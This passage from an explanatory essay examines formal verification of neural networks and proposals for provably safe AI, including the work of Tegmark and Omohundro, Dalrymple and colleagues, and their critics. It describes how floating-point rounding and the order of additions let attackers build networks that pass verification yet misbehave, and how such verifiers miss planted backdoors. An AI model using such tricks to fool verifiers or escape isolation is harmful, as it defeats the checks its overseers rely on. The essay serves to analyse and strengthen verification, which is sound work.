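2. They used the verifier to find the permitted change that brought the network closest to choosing another class. The right class was now ahead by less than the rounding errors.
3. They added random noise of at most two ten-millionths to patches of this image, keeping it within the permitted region, until the network as it actually ran chose the wrong class.

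Jia and Rinard's attack produced images that the network misclassified, although MIPVerify had reported that no such images existed. The attack worked on five implementations of the same network, running on CPUs and GPUs. Each implementation rounds differently, so the attack had to find separate images for each.

An image that gets this close to the limit by chance must be very rare, so the result poses little threat to a network whose owner trained it honestly. The danger is greater when the network comes from somebody else. Jia and Rinard also constructed networks whose weights made CROWN, an incomplete verifier, give wrong results. In 2021 Dániel Zombori and colleagues showed that an attacker could add a backdoor to any network, so that a secret pattern in the input would make it misbehave, and that MIPVerify would miss the backdoor completely because of rounding. They proposed changing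 all the weights very slightly, which disrupts the attack's carefully chosen numbers, but they expected other attacks to get round this defence.

Rounding also affected the competition. In 2025 the organisers discovered that the same counterexample could violate a property on one machine but not on another. They scored the results twice, once exactly and once allowing the output to miss the limit by a millionth. Excluding SobolBox, a tool whose proofs are not meant to be sound, they counted 7 wrong answers with exact scoring and 58 with the allowance. Ladner and colleagues explain that an allowance changes the problem, so one tool may correctly prove the exact property while another correctly finds a counterexample to the looser one. Since 2026 a counterexample that relies on the allowance has earned full points but has not counted as evidence against another tool's proof. The organisers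 also specified which version of the software decides whether a counterexample is valid, but acknowledged that this makes borderline results repeatable, not independent of the software.

### The order of additions

A verifier can account for rounding by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) argue that the resulting bounds can still miss the deployed network's output. They call a verifier theoretically sound if its bounds contain the network's exact output, and practically sound if they contain the output the deployed network produces. They conclude that none of the leading verifiers they knew of was practically sound.

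The sum of 10⁸, 1 and −10⁸ shows how a theoretically sound verifier can be wrong about a real computer. A verifier that adds the two large numbers first gets exactly 1, so its lower and upper bounds are both 1. A computer that adds 10⁸ and 1 first loses the 1 to rounding and gets 0, which is outside those bounds. An attacker could build this sum into a network so that the network behaves well when the result is 1 and badly when it is 0. The network would pass verification and misbehave only on machines that add in the other order. Szász and colleagues built adversarial networks that detect the order or precision of the calculations, and every verifier they tested was vulnerable.

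The order of additions can change even on the same machine. Companies that run language models process many users' requests together in batches, and the size of a batch can affect how the software groups its additions. The resulting differences are tiny, but they can change the choice between two almost equally likely words, and the rest of the answer may then diverge. In 2025 Horace He of Thinking Machines Lab reported asking a language model the same question 1,000 times, with the random choice of words switched off, and getting 80 different answers. When he used software that kept the order of additions the same for every batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical, although the model ran more slowly. Without such software, a theorem about the exact output of a language model would need an assumption about the batch size, which depends on how many other people are using the model.

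One remedy is to fix the order of the additions, provided that whoever runs the network keeps to it. Another is to allow for the rounding error that any order could produce. In 32-bit arithmetic, adding n numbers in any order gives an error of at most about (n − 1) × 2⁻²⁴ times the sum of their absolute values. For a unit that adds 1,000 numbers whose absolute values sum to 50, this bound is about 0.003. For the attacker's three numbers it is about 24, so a verifier that used the formula would not conclude that the sum is 1. These allowances grow from layer to layer and may become too large for a proof to succeed. The formula also does not cover some fast methods of computing image networks, which replace the plain sums with different calculations. Szász and colleagues argue that practical soundness takes far more computation than theoretical soundness. Work on practical soundness continues,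 for example in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026).

As a third remedy, Jia and Rinard suggest quantised networks, whose weights and inputs are whole numbers within a small range. Whole numbers give the same sum in any order. The prover must still check that no sum overflows, as one can in binary search, but this is much easier than dealing with rounding. Converting a network to whole numbers changes it slightly, so the proof has to be about the converted version.

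### Defining a pedestrian

A network with perfect arithmetic and a proof of robustness can still mistake a pedestrian for a lamp post, because robustness requires only that it gives the same answer for similar images. Proving that it recognises pedestrians would require a formal definition of which images show one, which nobody has. The definition would have to cover people in wheelchairs, pushing bicycles or half hidden behind a van. Von Neumann raised the same difficulty in 1948, when he doubted that anyone could fully describe how people recognise a triangle.

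The aircraft networks avoid this problem because engineers can define and measure their inputs, such as distance and speed. The problem does affect the competition's sentence classifier, one version of which is meant to recognise when somebody asks a chatbot whether it is human. Its designers generated rephrased versions of each question, used another network to turn each version into 30 numbers, and drew the smallest box that contained all the resulting points. A proof covers every point in the box, but not rephrasings that fall outside it or mistakes by the network that produces the numbers.

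The computer scientist Sanjit Seshia and his co-authors Dorsa Sadigh and Shankar Sastry examined this difficulty in a survey of what it would take to verify AI. They point out that any program that recognises pedestrians would lack a specification, whether or not it used a neural network. In machine learning, a set of labelled examples often takes the specification's place. The labels may be biased or wrong, and they cover only those examples, whereas a formal specification covers every possible input. For a camera image of 1,000 by 600 pixels, the number of possible inputs has more than 4 million digits.

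They mainly propose specifying what the whole system should do instead of what the network should recognise. Their example is a car with automatic emergency braking, in which a camera feeds images to a network and a controller applies the brakes. The car must keep a minimum distance from anything in its way. People can write down that requirement without defining a pedestrian, and then work out what the network must do for the car to meet it.

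Suppose that the car travels at 15 metres a second (54 kilometres an hour), takes half a second to react, slows by 7.5 metres a second every second, and must stop at least 2 metres from a stationary object. It covers 7.5 metres before braking and 15 metres while braking, so the network must report the object when it is at least 24.5 metres away. The network can mistake a pedestrian for a cyclist, or overlook one at 60 metres, and still meet the requirement. The example also shows that a good design can make some of a component's mistakes harmless, as von Neumann's majority votes did, so Dolcetti and colleagues go too far when they write that a system is only as strong as its weakest component. They have a better point when they complain that most research verifies only the network and ignores the steps that prepare its data and the other parts it works with.

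The requirement that a car keep its distance is incomplete, because a car that never moves also meets it. Seshia and his co-authors want to combine strict rules of this kind with quantities to maximise or minimise, such as travel time, and to rank them so that safety comes first. They also suggest inferring specifications from data or from how people behave. That might produce a usable definition of careful driving, but it would also reproduce the mistakes in those examples.

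Specifying the whole system removes much of the difficulty of defining a pedestrian, but the proof then needs a model of the surroundings and of how the camera records them, because the requirement is about objects on a road and the network receives only images. The image generator in the competition is a small attempt at such a model. It takes a distance and four numbers that control the scenery, and produces a picture of a car at that distance. A verifier then checks that a second network estimates the distance correctly for every picture in a certain range. This gives the property a physical meaning, but the generator is itself a trained network, and the proof covers only pictures that it can produce, which would exclude cars in fog if it had never learned to generate them.

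The model must also describe what other road users might do. If it lets them do anything, an accident is always possible, and the verifier will report many violations that would never happen in practice. Seshia and his co-authors propose using probabilities where people can estimate them reliably, and elsewhere allowing any behaviour within set limits. They would base models of human drivers partly on experiments in driving simulators. As with von Neumann's gates, the conclusion would then be a probability that depends on measurements.

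They also propose a way to handle false assumptions. An algorithm would examine the system and work out the weakest assumptions about its surroundings that guarantee the requirement. The car would check these assumptions while driving and respond if one failed, for example by slowing down or returning control to the driver. Early work had shown that this is possible in simple cases. Proposals for proving the safety of whole AI systems also rely on explicit models of the surroundings. Monitoring is a sensible addition to any such proof because it replaces an assumption made years earlier with a current measurement. However, it works only for assumptions that the car's sensors can check. The braking calculation, for instance, assumes that the tyres grip well enough to slow the car by 7.5 metres a second every second, and a car may not be able to measure how slippery the road ahead is until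 it brakes.

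## Proposals for AI systems with proven safety, 2023 to 2026

Some researchers want to prove the safety of AI systems that could do almost any intellectual work, including work that would help somebody make a weapon. The ways such systems might fail are harder to list than those of automatic brakes, which do only one job. "Provably Safe Systems" (2023) proposes proofs that would make safety certain, while "Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" (2024) also allows a proved limit on the probability of harm. Critics have often responded to the two papers as if they proposed the same guarantee.

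### Certainty from proof-carrying code

In *Provably safe systems* (2023), Tegmark and Omohundro argued that mathematical proof is the only path to controllable artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at most mental work. They built on proof-carrying code, an idea from George Necula's 1998 thesis. A program arrives with a proof that it meets a specification, and the computer checks the proof before running the program. Checking a proof is easy even when finding it is very hard, and the paper cites a proof checker written in 300 lines of Python.

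An untrusted AI could write both a program and the proof that it meets its specification. People would need to trust only the specification, the proof checker and the hardware. Tegmark and Omohundro want the check built into the hardware, so that a GPU would not run a program, and a drone would not fly, without a proof. Similar hardware could stop working outside a permitted area, or if a regulator stopped sending it short-lived digital tokens.

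In Tegmark and Omohundro's proposal, the programs that run would generally not be neural networks, which they consider too messy to verify. An AI would learn a skill as a neural network, and other AI tools would then extract the algorithm and rewrite it as ordinary code. This would avoid the explosion of cases that limits neural network verifiers. Tegmark and Omohundro expect no loss of performance, because they see the advantage of networks as learning algorithms, not running them. But this assumes there is a much simpler algorithm to extract, and von Neumann suspected that for some abilities the simplest complete description is the wiring itself.

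"Provably Safe Systems: The Only Path to Controllable AGI" (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) bases its argument that no other path exists on Gödel's completeness theorem, which says that any statement true in every model of a set of axioms has a proof from those axioms. The paper infers that if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it, and that a sufficiently powerful AI may find it. But the lack of a proof shows only that the axioms allow a violation, and the real world may contain something the axioms leave out that prevents it. For example, nobody can prove that a car will stop in time without an assumption about how well its tyres grip, but on a dry road it stops anyway. The inference holds for a finite machine that the axioms describe completely, though the only proof may be an impractical check of every state.

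Tegmark and Omohundro write that however intelligent an AI is, "it can't do what's provably impossible". That is true within the model, but a real machine can do things the model rules out, as Rowhammer showed. They acknowledge part of this problem in a closing list of research challenges, which includes finding ways to bound the errors in treating physical hardware as an ideal computer. Only in that list do they mention proofs that bad outcomes have probabilities below a set limit. They also say that an AI cannot fake safety by proving a false theorem. It might still get a faulty checker to accept one, as Ramana Kumar's "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture did in 2026.

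### A world model, a specification and a verifier

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, made a broader proposal. The 17 authors include Tegmark, Omohundro and Sanjit Seshia, who had proposed specifying what a whole car should do instead of what its network should recognise. They want the developers of sufficiently dangerous AI to have to show that it is safe, as the makers of aircraft and nuclear plants do. Their design has three parts:

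- The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI system affects its surroundings.
- The safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
- The verifier checks that the AI, or each of its outputs, meets the specification according to the world model.

In the notation A ⇒ (M ⊨ S), M now includes the surroundings as well as the AI. The verifier does not have to analyse the AI's inner workings if it can check the outputs. For example, a simple program can confirm that a railway timetable never puts two trains on the same stretch of track at once, however the AI produced it.

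Dalrymple and colleagues accept several kinds of guarantee. The strongest is a proof that the system never violates the specification in the world model. A weaker one is a proved upper limit on the probability of a violation. If neither is possible, they would accept an estimate of such a limit that becomes more accurate with more computation. A proved limit above zero allows some failures. If a million machines each have at most a one-in-a-million chance of failing on any day, the guarantee permits an average of up to one failure a day.

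The world model handles uncertainty much as Seshia and his co-authors had proposed for cars. It uses probabilities where people know the odds and a set of possible actions where they don't, and the proof must cover the worst of those actions. Suppose a household robot has a 0.1 per cent chance of hurting someone who stands still and a 2 per cent chance of hurting someone who steps backwards. If nobody can say how often people step backwards, the proof can guarantee only that the chance of injury is at most 2 per cent.

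All of these guarantees depend on the world model being right. A footnote in the paper gives a formula for the simplest case. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and the AI provably meets the specification in the model for n steps, then

> P(the specification holds in the real world) ≥ (1 − ε)ⁿ

This is von Neumann's formula for a faultless run, with errors in the model instead of faults in the gates. Suppose that the system takes one step a second and ε is one in a million:

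| Time in use | Steps | Guaranteed chance of meeting the specification |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 3,600 | 99.6% |
| 1 day | 86,400 | 92% |
| 1 week | 604,800 | 55% |
| 30 days | 2,592,000 | 7.5% |

The real chance of avoiding harm may be much higher, because most wrong predictions hurt nobody. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest deploying a system for a limited time and verifying it again before it continues. This helps if people correct the model between deployments. Otherwise, 30 one-day deployments with a chance of about 92 per cent each give the same 7.5 per cent overall as a single month-long deployment.

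A guarantee of 99.9 per cent for a year would require ε to be about 3 × 10⁻¹¹. Supporting that figure by observation, with 95 per cent confidence, would take 3,000 years of correct predictions. Butler and Finelli's problem therefore also applies to testing the world model. A vaguer model would make fewer errors, but the proof would be harder or impossible.

### Dickson's objections and the replies

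In 2024 Andrew Dickson argued that neither proposal would produce strong guarantees against major AI threats in the near term. Omohundro and several others answered him in an online discussion.

Dickson began by arguing that proofs are about symbols, not the physical world. Before the Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021, engineers used a verification tool to show that bugs would not cause the lander's software to fail. The proof did not cover the landing itself or what would happen if a transistor failed. About half of all Mars missions had failed, and one analysis attributed about a fifth of the risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate from about 50 to 40 per cent.

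Omohundro replied that engineers build reliable bridges from models whose limits they know, and that a computer could check a proof that a design follows their rules. Dalrymple and colleagues report that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and that better theory later brought the rate below 0.4 per cent. But another participant pointed out that the rules are written for well-meaning designers, and that someone who wanted a bridge to fall down could follow every rule and exploit whatever they omit. This is a serious problem for a scheme meant to let people use designs from an AI they do not trust.

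*On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who warned that a safety proof's relevance "might go out the window when physics next gets revised". Omohundro answered by citing the physicist Sean Carroll, who says that known theories already cover everything that happens under everyday conditions. New physics seems a smaller worry than ordinary behaviour that the model of the computer leaves out, which caused both Rowhammer and Spectre.

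Dickson also argued that proofs about physical systems would be so valuable that some would already exist if they were practical. A participant offered a partial counterexample, a 2015 proof by Jean-Baptiste Jeannin and colleagues about ACAS X, a collision-avoidance system for airliners. The proof covers part of the problem and assumes that the aircraft respond correctly and have no mechanical faults. Omohundro blames the shortage of proofs on sceptics, particularly De Millo, Lipton and Perlis, whose 1979 paper he thinks set computer science back by decades. Cost is a better explanation, because proving the seL4 kernel correct took many times the work of writing it, while chip makers adopted proofs soon after the expensive Pentium error.

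Dickson also objected that the threats people fear most are too complicated to model. To tell whether a chatbot's answer will mislead anyone, a model would have to predict who will read it and what they will believe. For biology, he cited a 2022 simulation that covered only 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells.

Omohundro replied that a proof does not always require a simulation. His example was a weight on a spring, which obeys the equation m × a = −k × x, where m is the mass, a the acceleration, k the stiffness of the spring and x the distance from the resting point. The total energy, ½mv² + ½kx², where v is the speed, stays constant, so a weight pulled 10 centimetres to one side and released can never get further than 10 centimetres from the resting point. Another participant doubted that anyone would find such a simple law for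 a mind built from neural networks. Omohundro agreed that intelligent behaviour is hard to predict and said that people could instead impose limits on it and prove that the system stays within them. This works for limits a machine can enforce, such as a maximum speed, but nobody knows how to enforce "never mislead anyone" in the same way.

Even a perfect model needs data about the starting conditions, and Dickson doubted that anyone could collect enough. Researchers at Google produced 1.4 petabytes of data by mapping about a millionth of a human brain, so a whole brain would take about 1.4 million petabytes. Dalrymple and colleagues accept in a footnote that physics alone cannot show whether a molecule is poisonous, since that also depends on facts about human cells. They propose inferring such facts from observations and allowing cautiously for what remains unknown. Dickson complained that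 they did not pursue the matter further. However, a proof can often cover a range of starting conditions without an exact measurement. The braking calculation holds for every speed up to 15 metres a second, so it is enough to establish that the car is not going faster than that. The objection is strongest when small differences in the starting conditions matter and nobody can measure them, as in a human body.

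Dickson expected AI to help with proofs, but he did not expect it to help with models and specifications until it was dangerously capable. He argued that experts had already spent millions of hours on the science that the models would need, so AI that was merely as good as an expert might not change much. Omohundro called this "our biggest challenge". By 2026 AI was writing proofs very quickly but still often got specifications wrong, which fits Dickson's distinction fairly well.

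His last objection was that a machine's owner cannot easily tell whether it matches the one the proof describes. Tegmark and Omohundro discuss an attack in which a chip factory adds a tiny capacitor that a rare instruction gradually charges until it gives an attacker access. A proof about the original circuit would not cover the altered chip. Omohundro proposes recording each component's history and adding sensors that erase the secret keys if anyone tampers with the device. These precautions are sensible, but someone has to test whether the sensors work.

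Some participants complained that Dickson was attacking a stronger claim than Dalrymple and colleagues had made. Dickson had written that supporters mostly wanted failure rates of zero, and a participant named Agustin answered that their paper allows bounds on probability. The 2024 plan for Safeguarded AI, a research programme at the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), where Dalrymple worked, allows them too. Dickson defended himself by quoting Tegmark and Omohundro, who do promise certainty, but his description does not fit the later paper by Dalrymple and colleagues. In the discussion, Omohundro was more modest about hardware, saying that people cannot prevent physical failures but can accurately bound their probability. A bound still depends on a model of the world, so most of Dickson's objections apply to it too.

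### Whether a world model only moves the problem

Zac Hatfield-Dodds gave a shorter version of the case against these proposals in *Formal Verification is Overrated* (2024). He maintains Hypothesis, a popular tool for testing Python programs on random inputs, and says he likes formal verification. But he thinks a world model only moves the problem, because somebody must then show that the model matches the world closely enough. He would rather spend the time listing the threats directly and asking why each would or would not be a problem.

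This objection is close to what Brian Cantwell Smith said about missile warnings in 1985. Dalrymple and colleagues had already replied that every approach to safety relies on beliefs about the world, and that a world model makes them explicit. They compare this with chess, where the rules are much simpler than a program that plays well. A regulator could examine a written model and challenge an assumption in it, which is much harder to do with a trained network. Moving the problem from the AI to the world model is therefore worthwhile if people can inspect the model more easily than the AI. They clearly can for a railway timetable. The chess comparison helps less with society or the human body, because people invented the rules of chess and so know them exactly.

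Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that if AI becomes able to carry out complicated and dangerous plans reliably, then sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This reply is less convincing, because the verifier needs a model that is right about every plan it approves, while an attacker needs to predict only the consequences of one plan that works and can adjust it along the way.

Hatfield-Dodds also thinks even a small language model has far too many weights to verify, and he dismisses proofs that treat the model's rounded numbers as exact. The record of neural network verifiers supports him, but his objection does not apply to a design that checks only the AI's outputs. That design has a different weakness, because it works only if the AI can affect the world only through the outputs that the verifier checks. Dalrymple and colleagues rely on similar isolation in their proposal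 to train a proof-writing AI that interacts only with a proof checker. In 2026, test environments that AI developers had assumed to be isolated turned out not to be. Isolation should therefore be included in the assumptions A, and people have to keep checking it while the system runs.

### Three proofs about a DNA synthesiser

A DNA synthesiser builds DNA molecules from a sequence of letters that the user sends. Both papers use it as an example because somebody could order the genetic material of a dangerous virus. What a proof can achieve depends on which of three requirements it covers.

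The easiest requirement is that the machine refuses users without credentials. Tegmark and Omohundro rightly call such specifications quite easy to write. If every order must carry a digital signature, the specification is that the machine starts only if the signature is valid. A digital signature is a number that anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can feasibly compute. Programmers could use existing methods to prove that the control software meets this specification. The proof would assume that the processor works and that nobody can bypass the software by wiring up the pumps directly.

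Even this proof does not guarantee that only authorised people use the machine. If a valid signature is one particular 128-bit number, an attacker making a billion guesses a second for a century would have about one chance in 10²⁰ of finding it. The protection is therefore very strong, but only probabilistic. It also assumes that there is no shortcut to forging signatures, which cryptographers believe but have not proved. A thief with a stolen key or an authorised user with bad intentions would still meet the specification.

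A second requirement is that the machine never makes a listed sequence. Dalrymple and colleagues include synthesisers that "provably cannot synthesize certain pathogens" among the tasks that need no complicated specification. No order that the machine accepts may contain a sequence on the list. This is a simple property of text, and proving it would need no biology. The chemistry occasionally inserts a wrong letter, so the proof would cover the sequence the software requests and not every molecule in the tube.

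The weakness of the list is that it cannot include every variant of a dangerous sequence, or any danger that nobody has discovered. A sequence of 1,000 letters has 3,000 variants that differ in one letter, and about 1.6 × 10²⁸ that differ in ten. The specification can cover these variants with a rule that rejects anything too similar to a listed sequence, and programmers could prove that the machine follows the rule. But only biologists can judge how similar is too similar, and their answer will be wrong for some sequences.

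The third requirement, that nothing the machine makes can harm anyone, is far beyond present science. Hatfield-Dodds said it would take roughly a thousand years of progress in microbiology, because people do not know what much of the genetic material in their own bodies does. Dalrymple and colleagues imagine an AI that uses a model of how molecules cause disease to verify that a sequence's risk of harmful use stays below a cautious limit. Limiting the probability of harm would not remove the difficulty, because somebody would first have to build that model. Averages would also be misleading, because an attacker would look for the sequences the model gets wrong.

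Omohundro objected that his critics had taken him to mean this third kind of proof, when he meant something much simpler. They had good reason to read him that way, because the 2023 paper describes AI that would refuse to produce biochemical designs unless they were "provably safe for humans". His later proposal is much better. A committee or government database would decide which sequences are safe and sign them, and the machine would provably make only signed sequences. This replaces the third requirement with the first, because the proof covers the signature and biologists remain responsible for judging what is harmful.

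### What the impossibility theorems assume

Some authors have claimed that guarantees for advanced AI are mathematically impossible. Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues used results about what computers can decide to argue that nobody can ensure that a sufficiently complex AI never does anything unsafe. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'*, from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, notes that many popular summaries took this to rule out designing complex AI without unintended consequences, which would have huge implications for formal verification. Omohundro's general answer to arguments from the halting problem, that engineers can choose to build systems they can verify, applies here.

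Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, proved a more precise result. They define three properties of a system that answers questions:

- It is safe if it never gives a false answer, though it may say "don't know".
- It is trusted if people assume that it is safe.
- It is an AGI if it has some chance of solving every problem for which a human has a provably correct solution.

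Their theorem states that no system can have all three properties. The simplest version of the proof uses a system A that evaluates whether programs always stop, and a program G that runs A on G itself. If A outputs that G always stops, G runs forever. If A outputs anything else, G stops at once. A safe system therefore cannot output that G always stops, because that would be false, and so G does stop. People who trust A can use this argument to prove that G stops, but A can never output that answer.

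The proof is correct, but its definitions are narrower than the words suggest. "Safe" means only that a system makes no false statements, not that it causes no harm. A system that says "don't know" about G has done nothing dangerous. "AGI" is defined so strictly that a system that surpassed every human at everything else would fail to qualify because of this one program. People have the same limitation. If G asked a particular person instead of A, that person could not correctly say that G stops, although a colleague could. A second AI could likewise answer correctly about the program that defeats A.

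Rina Panigrahy and Vatsal Sharan say that their result does not rule out a system with all three properties under looser definitions that could still be useful, and that they are not trying to show that human reasoning is superior to every machine. They also prove a similar limit for systems that give probabilities instead of definite answers, so accepting a small chance of error does not avoid the theorem.

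The theorem also does not rule out the hardware that Tegmark and Omohundro proposed, which would run only programs that come with a proof. If A had to supply the proofs, the hardware would not run G, even though G is harmless. Some harmless programs would be lost this way, but engineers could usually rewrite a useful one in a form that is easier to verify. The synthesiser's control software, for instance, does not need to run a verifier on its own code.
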